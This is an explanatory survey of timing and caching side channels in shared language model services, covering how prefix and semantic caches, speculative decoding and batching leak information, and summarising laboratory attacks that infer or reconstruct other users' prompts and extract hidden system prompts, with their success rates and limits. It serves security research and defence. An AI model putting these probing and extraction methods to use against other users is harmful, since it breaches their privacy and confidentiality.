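# Timing and caching side channels in shared language model services

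## How shared language model services work and where they can leak

A language model service runs a large language model on a provider's machines and answers requests over the internet, through a chat application or a programming interface (API) that other companies build on. Customers send text, called the prompt, and get back text the model generates. Nearly all customers share processors with others, and the provider avoids repeating calculations it has already done for any of them.

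Both practices save money but can leak information. A request that needs less work finishes sooner, and the amount of work can depend on what another person wrote. In computer security, an unintended signal that depends on secret data, such as a response time or a packet size, is called a side channel. The usual worry is that one tenant (a customer whose requests run on machines shared with other customers) learns something about another tenant's text without breaking into anything.

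Timing leaks are older than language models. A web page can sometimes find out whether a visitor's browser has already loaded a certain file, because files load faster from the browser's cache than from the network. Memory deduplication keeps one copy of identical memory pages belonging to different programs, and it leaks because writing to a shared page takes longer than writing to a private one. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, cite the processor attacks Meltdown and Spectre as infamous examples of using timing to tell whether data is cached.

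### From arrival to streamed answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A serving engine, the software that schedules requests and runs the model, handles these tokens in a few stages that are similar across services. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the stages in vLLM, a popular open-source engine.

A large service runs many copies of the model, and a router first picks one to handle each request. In the August 2025 code that Gordic describes, the router picks the copy with the lightest load, counting a waiting request four times as much as a running one. Other routers also use the prompt's text. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes clusters in which the router tends to send requests to a copy that has already processed the beginning of the same prompt, so the wording of a request can determine which queue it joins.

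Each request waits its turn at the engine, which works in steps. In each step, the model makes a single pass over a batch of tokens from several requests, and a token budget caps the batch size. The budget was 2,048 tokens in Sun and Xiao's tests, so longer prompts took several steps.

During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens. Decode is slower because, in its basic form, each token takes a separate pass through the model, and each pass needs the token before it. Most chat services stream the answer, sending tokens over an encrypted connection as the model generates them.

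A customer with a clock can measure the gaps between those pieces, and also the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Sun and Xiao write that delay as a sum:

time to first token = network and routing + waiting in the queue + the steps that process the prompt

Network time is mostly noise to an observer. The time a request spends waiting depends on how much work other users' requests have created. The time spent processing the prompt falls when the engine can skip part of it.

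### Why providers share machines and reuse work

Providers share GPUs (graphics processors) among users mostly to save money. An H200, a high-end GPU, rents for around $5 an hour according to Hugging Face's *Unlocking asynchronicity in continuous batching* (2026), and a single conversation cannot keep one busy. During decode, the GPU spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same fetch for one request or for a hundred. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a paper on serving systems, one request can fill a GPU during prefill, but decode needs tens to hundreds of concurrent requests to use the full memory bandwidth.

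Services usually group requests through continuous batching. The engine updates the batch at every step, so new requests can join as soon as others finish, without waiting for the longest answer in the batch. But a long prompt entering the batch stalls decoding for all the other requests while the model processes it, as *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes. Engines shorten the stall by splitting long prompts into chunks, but they do not eliminate it. The time between a tenant's tokens therefore depends partly on the length of other tenants' prompts.

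The savings that matter most for confidentiality come from the KV cache. For every token it processes, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores them so that the engine doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. This cuts the work per token from quadratic in the length of the text to linear, as Aravilli, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *From Attention to Disaggregation*. Reusing keys and values within a single request gives other customers no timings to compare.

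With prefix caching, the engine keeps the keys and values after a request has ended and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. Providers sell this as prompt caching, with large discounts. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.20 for tokens read from the cache, a fortieth as much. OpenAI's guide gives an example with a smaller discount, in which writing a prefix once and reusing it nine times costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without the cache. OpenAI also cites an example deployment, an agent with long fixed instructions, in which more than 90% of input tokens came from the cache. Caching also reduces waiting time. In early figures from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet period, Anthropic reported that caching a 100,000-token prompt cut the time to first token from 11.5 seconds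 to 2.4.

### A prefix hit in numbers

vLLM stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* sets out, the engine gives each full block a key, which it computes from the block's tokens together with everything before them. When a request arrives, the engine looks up the keys from the beginning of the prompt and stops at the first block it does not find. A request that finds reusable work is a cache hit, and one that finds none is a cache miss.

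Suppose two prompts begin with the same 1,024 tokens, made up of instructions and a contract, and end with different questions. The shared part fills exactly 64 blocks. When the second prompt arrives, the engine finds all 64 in its cache, skips their prefill and computes only the new question. If the prompts first differed at the 1,000th token, 62 full blocks, or 992 tokens, would still match. If they differed at the first token, nothing would match, because every block's key depends on that token.

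In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) ran this case on an otherwise idle Nvidia L40S with a model of 8 billion parameters. Requests waiting behind the hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier than they did behind a miss, a saving of roughly 0.07 milliseconds per token. Sun and Xiao inferred the work saved from when these waiting requests finished, rather than timing the prefill directly.

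Bigger models widen the gap between the time needed to compute a prompt token and the time needed to fetch a stored one. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) estimated from hardware specifications, assuming a fully busy GPU, that a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.45 milliseconds to compute a token and about 0.22 microseconds to fetch one, a ratio of about 2,000. The ratio measured on running servers is smaller because every request also has fixed overhead. In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the first token arrived in 22% of the uncached time when the prompts shared 2,119 tokens, and in 37% when they shared 1,447.

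Noise makes it harder to tell cache hits from misses by timing. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* lists network delay, batching and calls to outside tools among the sources of this noise. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the timing difference between hits and misses disappears as a server fills up, because queueing comes to dominate the delay. That finding concerns the timing of the hit request itself, however, and Sun and Xiao have since detected hits on busy servers from the delays of requests queued behind them.

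A cache hit also requires an unbroken match from the first token, so an observer testing for a sentence in the middle of a prompt needs to know everything before it, including any instructions the application added. Prompts must contain at least 1,024 tokens to be cached on OpenAI's recent models and 512 on Anthropic's newest. Providers say cached entries last from about five minutes to 24 hours, which limits how far back an observer can look.

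A probe is a request sent to learn whether a text is already in the cache. It does not always require measuring response time, because many APIs report the number of cached tokens with the answer and charge less for them. To guard against timing attacks, vLLM offers a cache salt, a value that the engine mixes into the key of the first block so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities also lists the timing weakness as *CVE-2025-46570* (GitLab, 2025).

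### Other shortcuts whose timing depends on the text

A semantic cache sits in front of the model and returns an earlier answer when a new question is similar in meaning, even if the wording differs. A hit skips the model's prefill and decode, so it can save far more time than a shared prefix. *InputSnatch* (2024) measured clear timing differences in both prefix and semantic caches, and *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) includes similarity matching among the ways that leakage extends beyond exact prefixes. An observer can get a hit without guessing the exact wording, but a fast reply shows only that someone asked a similar enough question.

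Speculative decoding speeds up the slow decode phase. A method that takes little compute, often a much smaller model, drafts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks the whole draft in a single pass, from left to right. It always accepts a token if it gives that token at least as high a probability as the draft method did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the main model's probability to the draft method's. At the first rejection, it substitutes its own token. Gordic stresses that the accept-and-reject rule leaves the output's statistics exactly the same as without drafting.

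The speed of generation varies with the text. If each draft has three tokens and, for simplicity, each token is accepted with the same probability *a* once the ones before it have been accepted, one pass yields 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ tokens on average. The leading 1 is the token that the main model always contributes. The average is 3.4 tokens a pass for a stock phrase with *a* = 0.9 and 1.9 for unusual text with *a* = 0.5. Some variants widen this gap. Aravilli and colleagues describe one that uses longer drafts in predictable passages and shorter ones in unpredictable passages. The timing depends on the words of the answer itself, so it varies even if no second customer shares anything.

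Streaming exposes the timing of token generation to anyone who can observe the network traffic. Encryption hides a packet's content but not its size or arrival time. When a service sends each token, or each group of accepted draft tokens, as soon as it is ready, packet sizes give a rough measure of text length and arrival times show how decoding progressed. Services could hide most of this timing by sending the finished answer in one piece, but users would then see nothing until it was complete.

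### Who is watching, and what they can learn

Researchers consider three kinds of observer when they study these leaks. In most cache studies, the observer is another customer of the same service who has an ordinary account, sends requests and times the responses. This customer never sees the victim's traffic and has to infer everything from the state of shared machines.

Someone watching a victim's encrypted network traffic, such as the operator of an office network or an internet provider, can see the sizes and times of the packets without having an account with the service or sending it anything. Separating customers' caches does not protect against this observer.

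The remaining observer is a customer behind the same gateway. A gateway, also called a relay or reseller, forwards many customers' requests to model providers, often under its own account. The big providers now keep caches separate between accounts or organizations, but Sun and Xiao observe in *Isonomy* that relay and reseller customers who share an account still share a cache. An ordinary application that serves all its users from one account has the same problem, and OpenAI suggests that developers assign each user a separate cache key to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing".

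The information these observers can obtain also varies. Cache membership inference means finding out whether a given text is in the cache, and so whether someone recently sent it. The observer must already have the text, but Sun and Xiao argue that the inference can be harmful even when the text is public. A hit on a published document, or on an application's known instructions, reveals that somebody used it and when, which can be enough to monitor a person's activity or estimate how widely people use a product. Their defence therefore does not exempt public text.

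Topic or attribute inference reveals a property of the text, such as that a conversation concerns an illness or names a certain city, but not its wording. Templates make this easier. NVIDIA gives the example of a travel assistant that wraps every question in the same fixed instructions. An attacker who knows those instructions only has to find the destination and the month, and a few membership tests could reveal them. The date, which the application adds and the user never types, can also leak. A network observer instead infers topics from the overall pattern of the traffic.

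Reconstruction, the recovery of text the attacker did not already have, is the most serious leak and requires the most conditions to hold. Through a cache, it takes a long run of correct membership answers while the victim's entry remains in the cache. Probing also makes later answers unreliable, because each probe writes its own text into the cache, and repeating the probe will then produce a hit whether or not the victim ever sent that text. A strong membership result is therefore weak evidence of reconstruction. Sun and Xiao's membership attack is among the most accurate, and they claim only membership for it.

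### How to measure a leak

Two rates describe how well a test can tell whether a text is in the cache. The detection rate is the share of cached texts that the test reports as cached, and the false-positive rate is the share of uncached texts that it wrongly reports as cached. The test's advantage is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which ranges from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a test that is always right. A test with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate has an advantage of 0.98. If half the texts are in the cache, a single observation with this test gives the right answer with probability (1 + 0.98)/2, or 99%.

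Advantage describes a timing test at a single cut-off, which is how fast a reply must be to count as a hit. Average precision covers the whole range of cut-offs. Precision is the share of "cached" answers that are right. To get the average, one sorts the replies from fastest to slowest, loosens the cut-off one reply at a time, and averages the precision at each step that adds a true hit. A perfect test scores 1, while guessing scores about the share of hits in the sample. In the audits that Gu and colleagues ran in 2024, with equal numbers of attempted hits and misses, guessing would have scored about 0.5, and the services where they detected caching scored between 0.70 and 1.00. At least five providers have made changes since then.

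Samples with equal numbers of hits and misses are useful for comparing tests, but they give a misleading picture of how a test performs in practice. Usually, hardly any of an attacker's candidate texts are in the cache, and then even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than there are hits. The table applies the test above, with its 99% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, to 10,000 candidates.

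| Candidates in the cache | Correct "cached" answers | False alarms | Share of "cached" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (1 in 4) | 2,475 | 75 | 97% |
| 100 (1 in 100) | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 (1 in 1,000) | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 (1 in 10,000) | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. Only the rarity of the text has changed.

Sun and Xiao report this calculation for their own attack, which is unusual and welcome. With the server at up to half its capacity, the attack gave 1 false alarm in 782 trials, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.61% at 95% confidence. If the rate is no higher than that, at least 62% of "cached" answers are right when 1% of the candidates are in the cache, but only at least 14% when 0.1% are. Even at the observed rate of 1 in 782, somewhat more than half of the "cached" answers would be wrong if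 0.1% of the candidates were in the cache.

How far an observer can trust the test therefore depends heavily on what they already know. Someone testing thousands of guesses about an unknown customer's secrets is in the lower rows of the table. A rival who knows that a law firm is working from one of four draft contracts is in the top row and can mostly trust the result.

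## Laboratory experiments on shared prompt caches

In these experiments, researchers usually run a serving engine on their own machines and play both victim and attacker. The attacker sends guesses and watches how fast the answers arrive, or in what order. Because the researchers know what the victim wrote, they can count how often the attacker is right. They also decide what the attacker knows at the start, which explains much of the variation in success rates, from 12.5% to 100%.

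### Confirming a known document

The easiest task is cache membership inference on a long document. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* tested it with a document summarizer that the researchers built on DeepSeek's commercial API. The summarizer sent every user's documents through one developer account, so its users shared a cache. The paper's figures changed between the 2024 preprint and the 2025 journal version, and those below come from the journal version.

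The attacker had 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and wanted to know which of them the victim had uploaded. DeepSeek responded quickly to cached documents of any length, but its response time for uncached documents increased with their length. With one probe per document, the attack was 89% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 5%. A rival could use such an attack to learn which financial statements an investment firm had uploaded, and so which companies the firm was thinking of buying.

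The attacker needed the exact text, a shared account and an unexpired cache entry. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not force entries out of DeepSeek's cache, so they could repeat a test only after the old entries had expired. None of the other experiments below used a commercial provider's shared cache.

### Filling in a known template

Two of the studies gave the attacker the fixed template that an application wraps around its users' input.

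*InputSnatch* tested a timing attack on a medical consultation form with six fields, including age, disease history and symptoms. The server ran vLLM 0.6.2 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on eight Nvidia A40 GPUs. The attacker knew the template and had learned from about 16,000 real patient descriptions which answers tend to occur together. The time to first token fell with each additional matching cache block, so the attacker could tell how far into the form a guess was correct. After enough calibration, the timing test identified the matching fields in at least 97% of trials.

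Guessing the answers was much harder. The attacker had five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and a cache with room for 250,000 tokens. The most successful method for the disease field guessed it correctly in 62% of cases, but guessed the whole form in only 9.5%. The most successful method for whole forms guessed 12.5% of them, and found the disease in 54% of cases. Even drawing answers at random from the learned lists found the disease in 45.5% of cases, so much of the success seems to come from how short the list of common diseases is.

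Without the limits, the share of complete forms rose to 49%, but the method that achieved this averaged about 500,000 attempts and more than 21 hours per form. A fine-tuned language model found 54% of the diseases with unlimited time but none within the limits. According to the paper, the attack also cannot tell whose form it has recovered, which significantly limits its practical use.

*I Know What You Asked*, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of responses instead of their speed. It targets SGLang, another widely used open-source engine. SGLang's default scheduler sorted waiting requests by how much of each prompt was already in the cache, longest match first. A guess that matched even one more token of the victim's text than the other guesses therefore moved up the queue, and the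 attacker saw its answer come back out of order.

Wu and colleagues ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The attacker knew how the engine schedules requests and which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it uses, and had a copy of the same model to propose likely next tokens. They report success rates of 99% when the attacker knows the template and tries to recover the input, 98% when it knows the input and tries to recover the template, and 95% when it knows neither. These rates include partial recoveries, while the table counts only complete ones.

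| Prompts tested | Whole prompt recovered, nothing known | Input recovered, template known | Guesses per token, nothing known | Guesses per token, template known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts | 56 | 170 | 212 | 132 |
| 153 role-play prompts | 120 | 151 | 126 | 68 |
| 1,000 single instructions | 899 | 997 | 172 | 50 |

The fill-in-the-blank prompts came from an online marketplace and were full of emojis, typos and odd layouts, which the attacker's model predicted badly. Most of that difficulty disappeared once the attacker knew the template. In one case, 60 guesses were enough to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height. The guess counts exclude the filler requests that the attack also sends to make the order readable, so the real traffic would be heavier.

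### Recovering unknown text

An attacker without a template reconstructs a prompt one token at a time, and the number of guesses per token varies widely. In the PromptPeek tests, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but the averages ranged from dozens to hundreds because a few tokens took thousands. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses when the attacker had no background knowledge and 24 when it had some. For a prompt requesting the translation of a Turkish sentence, the attacker had not found the sentence's first token after 1,200 guesses.

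Because the match must be unbroken, a single token that the attacker cannot guess can end the recovery. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens that are hard to guess are mostly nouns and words tied to the user's secret, while words like "how" and "the" are easy. The share of tokens recovered therefore probably overstates the share of secrets recovered.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* targeted system prompts, the hidden instructions that an application's developer puts before every conversation. The researchers ran a chatbot on SGLang 0.3.0 with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and two A100 GPUs. The attacker was on the same local network and could both use the chatbot and send text directly to the engine behind it. A single measurement of the time to first token detected 88% of one-token cache hits, with a 10% false-positive rate. Combining repeated measurements raised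 the detection rate to 99% and cut the false-positive rate to 0.3%.

The complete attack recovered tokens with 89.0% accuracy and needed about 111 queries for each one. At March 2025 API prices, each recovered token cost between 0.1 cents on DeepSeek's chat model and 16 cents on OpenAI's o1. The 89% figure is not the share of prompt text recovered, and most recoveries were short. Out of 200 target prompts, the attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens from the best 100 and 17.9 from the best 50. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries. A dozen tokens is often little more than an opening like "Imagine you are a travel itinerary planner", most of which a good guesser could supply without the attack. The paper attributes the short recoveries to the program that predicts the next token, since the timing test was already close to perfect.

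The set-up also favored the attacker. The target prompts came from a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic prompts, and the attacker trained its predictor on the rest. System prompts are also unusually convenient targets because the application sends them again with every conversation. If a system prompt drops out of the cache, the attacker can restore it by starting a conversation with the chatbot, which wouldn't work for a private message that its author sent only once.

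Because guessing was the bottleneck, *OPTILEAK* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) kept PromptPeek's signal and tried to improve the guesses. The attacker knows the victim's field, medicine or finance, but not the prompt's wording or template, and trains a small model on public questions from that field. The server ran SGLang with the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On a set of finance questions, training cut the average number of requests per token from 241 to 19, a 12.48-fold reduction. The reductions were smaller for medical exam questions (from 42 to 22) and questions about medical research (from 629 to 209).

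With a limit of 1,000 requests, the trained attacker recovered 90% of the finance questions, up from 2% before training. It recovered 55% of the exam questions, up from 37%, and 31% of the research questions, up from 3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the large gain in finance to the consistent phrasing of those questions. People typing into a chat window probably phrase their questions less consistently, so the 12-fold figure looks to me like a best case.

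An attacker trained for finance needed 54% more requests on the medical research questions than one with no training.

### Why reconstruction is harder than confirmation

An attacker needs only one correct guess to confirm a text but a long series of them to reconstruct one, and how hard each guess is depends on how finely the engine matches prompts. SGLang matches token by token, but vLLM matches in blocks of 16, so the attacker learns nothing until all 16 tokens are right. With a 50% chance of guessing each token, an attacker would get a whole block right once in 65,536 tries. According to *InputSnatch*, DeepSeek used 64-token blocks in 2024 and OpenAI used 128-token blocks. Templates help the attacker so much because they fill most of a block with known text.

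Some private details are easy to guess without measuring response times. *CacheSolidarity* ran a detector for personal information over four public collections of prompts and flagged between 19% and 76% of the prompts in each. With the flagged details hidden, a standard language model recovered them in 23% to 53% of the flagged prompts, depending on the collection. But the paper's examples of flagged details include public facts such as Barack Obama's visit to Berlin, so these rates are weak evidence of how easily a model could guess medical records or account numbers.

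The victim's entry also has to stay in the cache while the attacker guesses. With up to about 200 simulated users, each sending a request roughly every four minutes, PromptPeek recovered nearly the whole prompt. Above that number, the recovered length fell sharply because other users' text pushed the victim's out of memory. Reducing the GPU's usable memory below 70 gigabytes had a similar effect. A Llama 3 model with a more compact KV cache left room for more guesses, and the attack recovered all 153 role-play prompts in full. Wu and colleagues note that engines are starting to move old entries to ordinary memory or disk, which would give an attacker more time.

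The attacker's own guesses also take up space in the cache, and they leave entries that the attacker could later mistake for the victim's. To address this, the system-prompt attack cleared the cache between measurements. Clearing the cache also removes the victim's entry, so this approach is acceptable only if the victim's text will be sent again.

Wu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that three conditions together make an attack possible: cache entries persist for as long as memory allows, customers can observe whether their requests reused an entry, and customers have wide control over what they send and how often. They disclosed the attack to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, which employed three of the researchers. Their paper reports an acknowledgement from ByteDance and continuing talks with SGLang. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* reports separate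 disclosures in September 2024, and SGLang's team told its researchers that they were one of two groups to report the problem within the same week.

### Similar questions in a semantic cache

With a semantic cache, hits return in milliseconds and misses can take seconds, so an attacker can usually tell them apart by timing. A hit still leaves the exact content of the earlier prompt uncertain, because the cache matches prompts that are similar in meaning.

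*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, in front of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The victim asked, in any wording, for help planning a meeting about a named patient with a certain illness. The attacker tried to find out whether the victim had asked about a particular name and illness. One probe detected 407 of 500 such requests (81.4%), with an average false-positive rate of 4.5%. Five differently worded probes detected 95.4%, with an average false-positive rate of 5.6%.

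The averages obscure the most harmful mistakes, in which a question about the same person with a different illness sets off a false alarm. This happened 11.6% of the time with one probe and 15.2% with five, whereas unrelated questions caused a false alarm only 0.4% of the time with one probe. Suppose the attacker knows that Alice's doctor asked about one of ten equally likely illnesses, and probes for heart disease. At these rates, a hit would be right about 44% of the time after one probe and about 41% after five, although the extra probes would find more of the true cases.

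*InputSnatch* tested an attack on a legal advice service that used GPTCache. The attacker learned from a corpus of 200,000 legal questions and answers in 13 areas of law, then tried to trigger the stored answers to cached questions that GPT-4 had written for the test, about 30 per area. The success rate ranged from 43% for infringement cases to 100% for property disputes, traffic accidents, and demolition and resettlement. From a successful attempt, the attacker learns what kind of legal trouble somebody has, and perhaps some details, but not the words they used.

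### Documents in the middle of a prompt

Many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application looks up relevant documents and inserts them into the prompt before the model answers. Private instructions or conversation history usually come before these documents, which defeats ordinary prefix attacks. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a 300-token document. A cache hit was 17.68 milliseconds faster than a miss when the attacker knew everything that came before the document. Without that knowledge, the difference was 0.06 milliseconds, far below the noise.

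Newer software, such as the open-source LMCache, can reuse a document's keys and values wherever the document appears, recomputing only some of them to fit the new context. But the stored values depend on the text that preceded the document when the engine first computed them, and *KV-Repurpose* (2026) found that names from that earlier text occasionally appeared in answers after reuse. Sun and colleagues built SpliceLeak, an attack that uses timing to try to recover the private text before a shared document. They tested it on vLLM with LMCache, using two 7-billion-parameter models and four A40 GPUs, and report success rates of up to 100%.

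The evidence for the separate steps varies in strength. With a context of 16,000 tokens, responses took an average of 7,656 milliseconds when the document was cached and 8,120 when it was not. The paper calls this a deterministic signal, based on 30 measurements and a p-value of 0.025. That p-value indicates that the averages probably differ, but it doesn't show that a single response reveals whether the document was cached. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, these numbers imply an advantage of only about 0.2 to 0.35 for a single observation.

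The timing also revealed the length of the hidden text to within about 30 tokens, though elsewhere the paper describes this step as accurate to a single token. Recovering the words requires knowing the exact length.

In 30 tests with a known template and five candidate illnesses, the attack identified the right one every time, with about 21 requests. According to the paper, wrong guesses in these tests broke the prefix match and forced a full prefill, so an ordinary prefix hit may account for the result. The more novel tests recovered ten tokens of hidden text in each of 65 tasks, at 63 requests per token. In all 65, however, the researchers made sure that the true token was on the attacker's short list of candidates, so that they could test the signal separately from the guessing. They expect free-form text to need much longer lists.

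SpliceLeak also requires the attacker to reach the same server as the victim, to know or guess which document the victim's application retrieved, and to share the document cache with other tenants. The experiments make a good case that reusing documents in this way can leak information through timing, but they do not yet show that a stranger could read an unknown medical history. The paper also proposes a defence, SpliceDefense.

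### What strengthens or weakens the signal

*CacheSolidarity*, which proposes a defence for vLLM, first tested when cache hits and misses can be told apart by response time. It timed both on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using Nvidia A100 and newer H100 GPUs, and calculated how much the two distributions of response times overlap. The overlap ranges from 0, where hits and misses can always be told apart, to 1, where they are indistinguishable. One minus the overlap is the highest advantage that any test could get from a single response time.

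Hit and miss times overlapped less with longer shared prefixes and larger models, and on larger models hits stood out at shorter prefix lengths. On the smallest model, recomputing the prompt took so little time that hits and misses looked alike. Faster hardware also narrowed the gap between hits and misses, as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model processed misses much more quickly on an H100 than on an A100. Services have been buying faster GPUs but also running larger models on longer prompts, so it is hard to predict from these measurements whether the leak will grow or shrink.

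Heavy load masked the timing signal on every model. PromptPeek, which uses the order of the queue, was also less effective under load, but because the victim's cache entry was lost.

Different conditions explain much of the difference between these measurements and the system-prompt experiment, in which a single matching token in a 15-token prompt was detectable. That experiment used a large model, an engine that matches single tokens, and many measurements of the same guess, while the overlap in these measurements describes a single observation. Attackers who can repeat a measurement can average out much of the noise if they can keep their own earlier requests from affecting the result.

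### From a few machines to a large service

When a service runs on one server, the attacker's request always reaches the cache that holds the victim's text. A large service has many servers, and the request may go to one that doesn't hold that text. Wu and colleagues call this a non-trivial research question and leave it to future work. Wang and colleagues argue that the problem is shrinking, because companies including Google, Microsoft and ByteDance are developing pools of cached text that many servers can use. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure how often two strangers' requests would use the same pool.

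The laboratory engines also shared their caches among all users. If a provider keeps each account's cache separate, an attacker who doesn't share the victim's account may have nothing to probe. OpenAI's 1,024-token minimum would stop an attacker from reconstructing a prompt from its first word, as in the SGLang experiments, because the first cache hit would require more than a thousand correct tokens.

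The tested versions, SGLang 0.3.0 and vLLM 0.6.2, also date from 2024, and vLLM has since added its cache salt. Simulated users sent benchmark questions at a steady rate, which poorly represents the bursts of real traffic. Among the reconstruction experiments, only *InputSnatch* imposed a commercial provider's rate limits. A provider might also notice several thousand nearly identical requests, and experiments on a private server cannot test whether it would.

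Most of these experiments also begin with a victim's prompt already in the cache. On a public service, the attacker would not know whether anyone had sent a prompt worth finding, and a recovered prompt would not normally identify its sender. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could target a coworker known to use a particular template, or a service whose prompts include the customer's name and account number.

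## Laboratory experiments on batching and scheduling

The cache attacks described so far measure how fast the answers to the attacker's own probes come back, or in what order. But a cache hit also changes the timing of other requests on the same server, even those that share no text with the request that hit the cache. In some configurations, requests in the same batch can also change each other's answers.

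### Delays without shared text

A heavy user slows everyone else down because requests share queues and batches. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) measured this with two clients. One sent requests at a fixed rate, and the other sent more requests and asked for longer answers. The first client waited up to 60 times as long for its first token as it would have with its own share of the GPU.

Requests also slow each other down during decode. A step takes as long as the combined work of all the requests in it, so one customer's long document delays another customer's next token. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), adding one request with a 128,000-token context to the batch raised the time per token of a 10,000-token request by 38%, to 11.1 milliseconds. Adding two such requests raised it by 80%.

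Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that, on a laboratory vLLM server, the time between a customer's own tokens grows almost linearly with the total KV cache in use. This happens because each decode step has to read the stored keys and values of every running request.

A customer can learn about other people's private text from a server's load only if the amount of work depends on that text, as it does with prefix caching.

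### Where the time saved by a hit goes

For *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of ten serving engines, including vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp. All ten run in steps, never idle while work is waiting, and by default admit waiting requests in order of arrival.

When a probe beginning with 1,024 cached tokens reaches the front of such a queue, the engine skips those tokens and starts the next request sooner. Every request behind the probe finishes earlier by the full time the engine would have spent on them. The effect lasts until the queue is empty and the engine has nothing to do. In the example from the first section, all 16 requests waiting behind a 1,024-token hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

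The engine releases results only at the end of a step, so skipping a few tokens can let a later request finish a whole step sooner. In one experiment on an idle server, a cache hit on a single block of 16 tokens made most of the later answers arrive about 160 milliseconds sooner, but barely changed when the probe's own first token arrived. Timing the probe gave an advantage of 0.07 over guessing, while timing the later requests gave an advantage of 0.987.

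Requests that are already generating also speed up when the probe hits the cache. Sun and Xiao had 16 answers streaming when the probe arrived, and a cache hit made the next six tokens of those answers arrive 8 to 279 milliseconds earlier, depending on how much text was cached.

SGLang passes on the saving in the same way, with advantages of 0.957 to 0.983 on an idle server. The version tested, 0.5.16, admits requests in order of arrival, whereas PromptPeek, the attack by Wu and colleagues, needed a scheduler that serves the request with the longest cache match first. An engine without that scheduler can therefore still leak through the queue.

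Spying through a shared queue is an old idea. Sun and Xiao cite a 2017 attack that inferred what other web pages were doing from delays in Chrome's shared task queue. Such attacks require the victim to be active while the attacker is measuring, but an attack on a shared prompt cache can work after the victim has gone offline, as long as the text they sent is still stored.

Another account's cached text can also slow a request instead of speeding it up. Some newer models combine ordinary attention with a variant that needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text. With one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM stopped partway through a prompt to store this summary at the point where another account's cached text ended. The request reused nothing and took 11 to 25 milliseconds longer than it did without the other account's text in the cache, and the two sets of times did not overlap.

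### Replaying production traffic

Sun and Xiao's attacker has a few ordinary accounts and a candidate text, and wants to know whether another customer has recently sent that text. The attacker sends it as a probe, along with unrelated short requests that share its queue, and uses the short requests' finishing times to infer whether the engine skipped any work on the probe. The attacker doesn't need the probe's own answer. The attack counts steps instead of milliseconds, so the existing queue length has little effect on it.

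The attacker needs the exact text from its first token, and the probe has to reach a server that still holds the victim's entry and has spare memory. Ideally, no other customer's request joins the queue during the measurement, which takes a fraction of a second, although many such interruptions turned out to be harmless.

To see how often these conditions hold, the researchers replayed a public record of Microsoft Azure's language model traffic from 2023. They used one L40S GPU running vLLM 0.26 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. With the server at half of capacity, other users sent 2.3 to 2.9 requests a second, and the server was typically processing 39 to 53 requests at once. In each trial, the victim sent the secret text once and the attacker tried once to detect it.

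The advantage was between 0.98 and 1.00 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, both without other traffic and at up to half of capacity. These figures come from the second and third of three runs. The first had a design flaw that cut the advantage for the shortest texts to as little as 0.50. Sun and Xiao fixed the design before collecting data for the second run, then repeated that run without changing any settings, so they probably didn't tune the attack to chance results in one set of trials.

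Timing the probe itself worked much less well on the busy server. For a 1,024-token text, its advantage ranged from −0.03 (no better than guessing) to 0.19. In the second run, the median times for hits and misses differed by at most 16 milliseconds, while individual times had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds. *CacheSolidarity* found that load hides the difference between hits and misses. These measurements are consistent with that finding, but only for the probe's own response.

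The result also held for other traffic and another kind of model. With the six busiest hours of BurstGPT, a record of mostly short API calls, the advantage was again 0.98 or higher. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose step times vary with the content of the text, the advantage was at least 0.948 at loads up to half of capacity.

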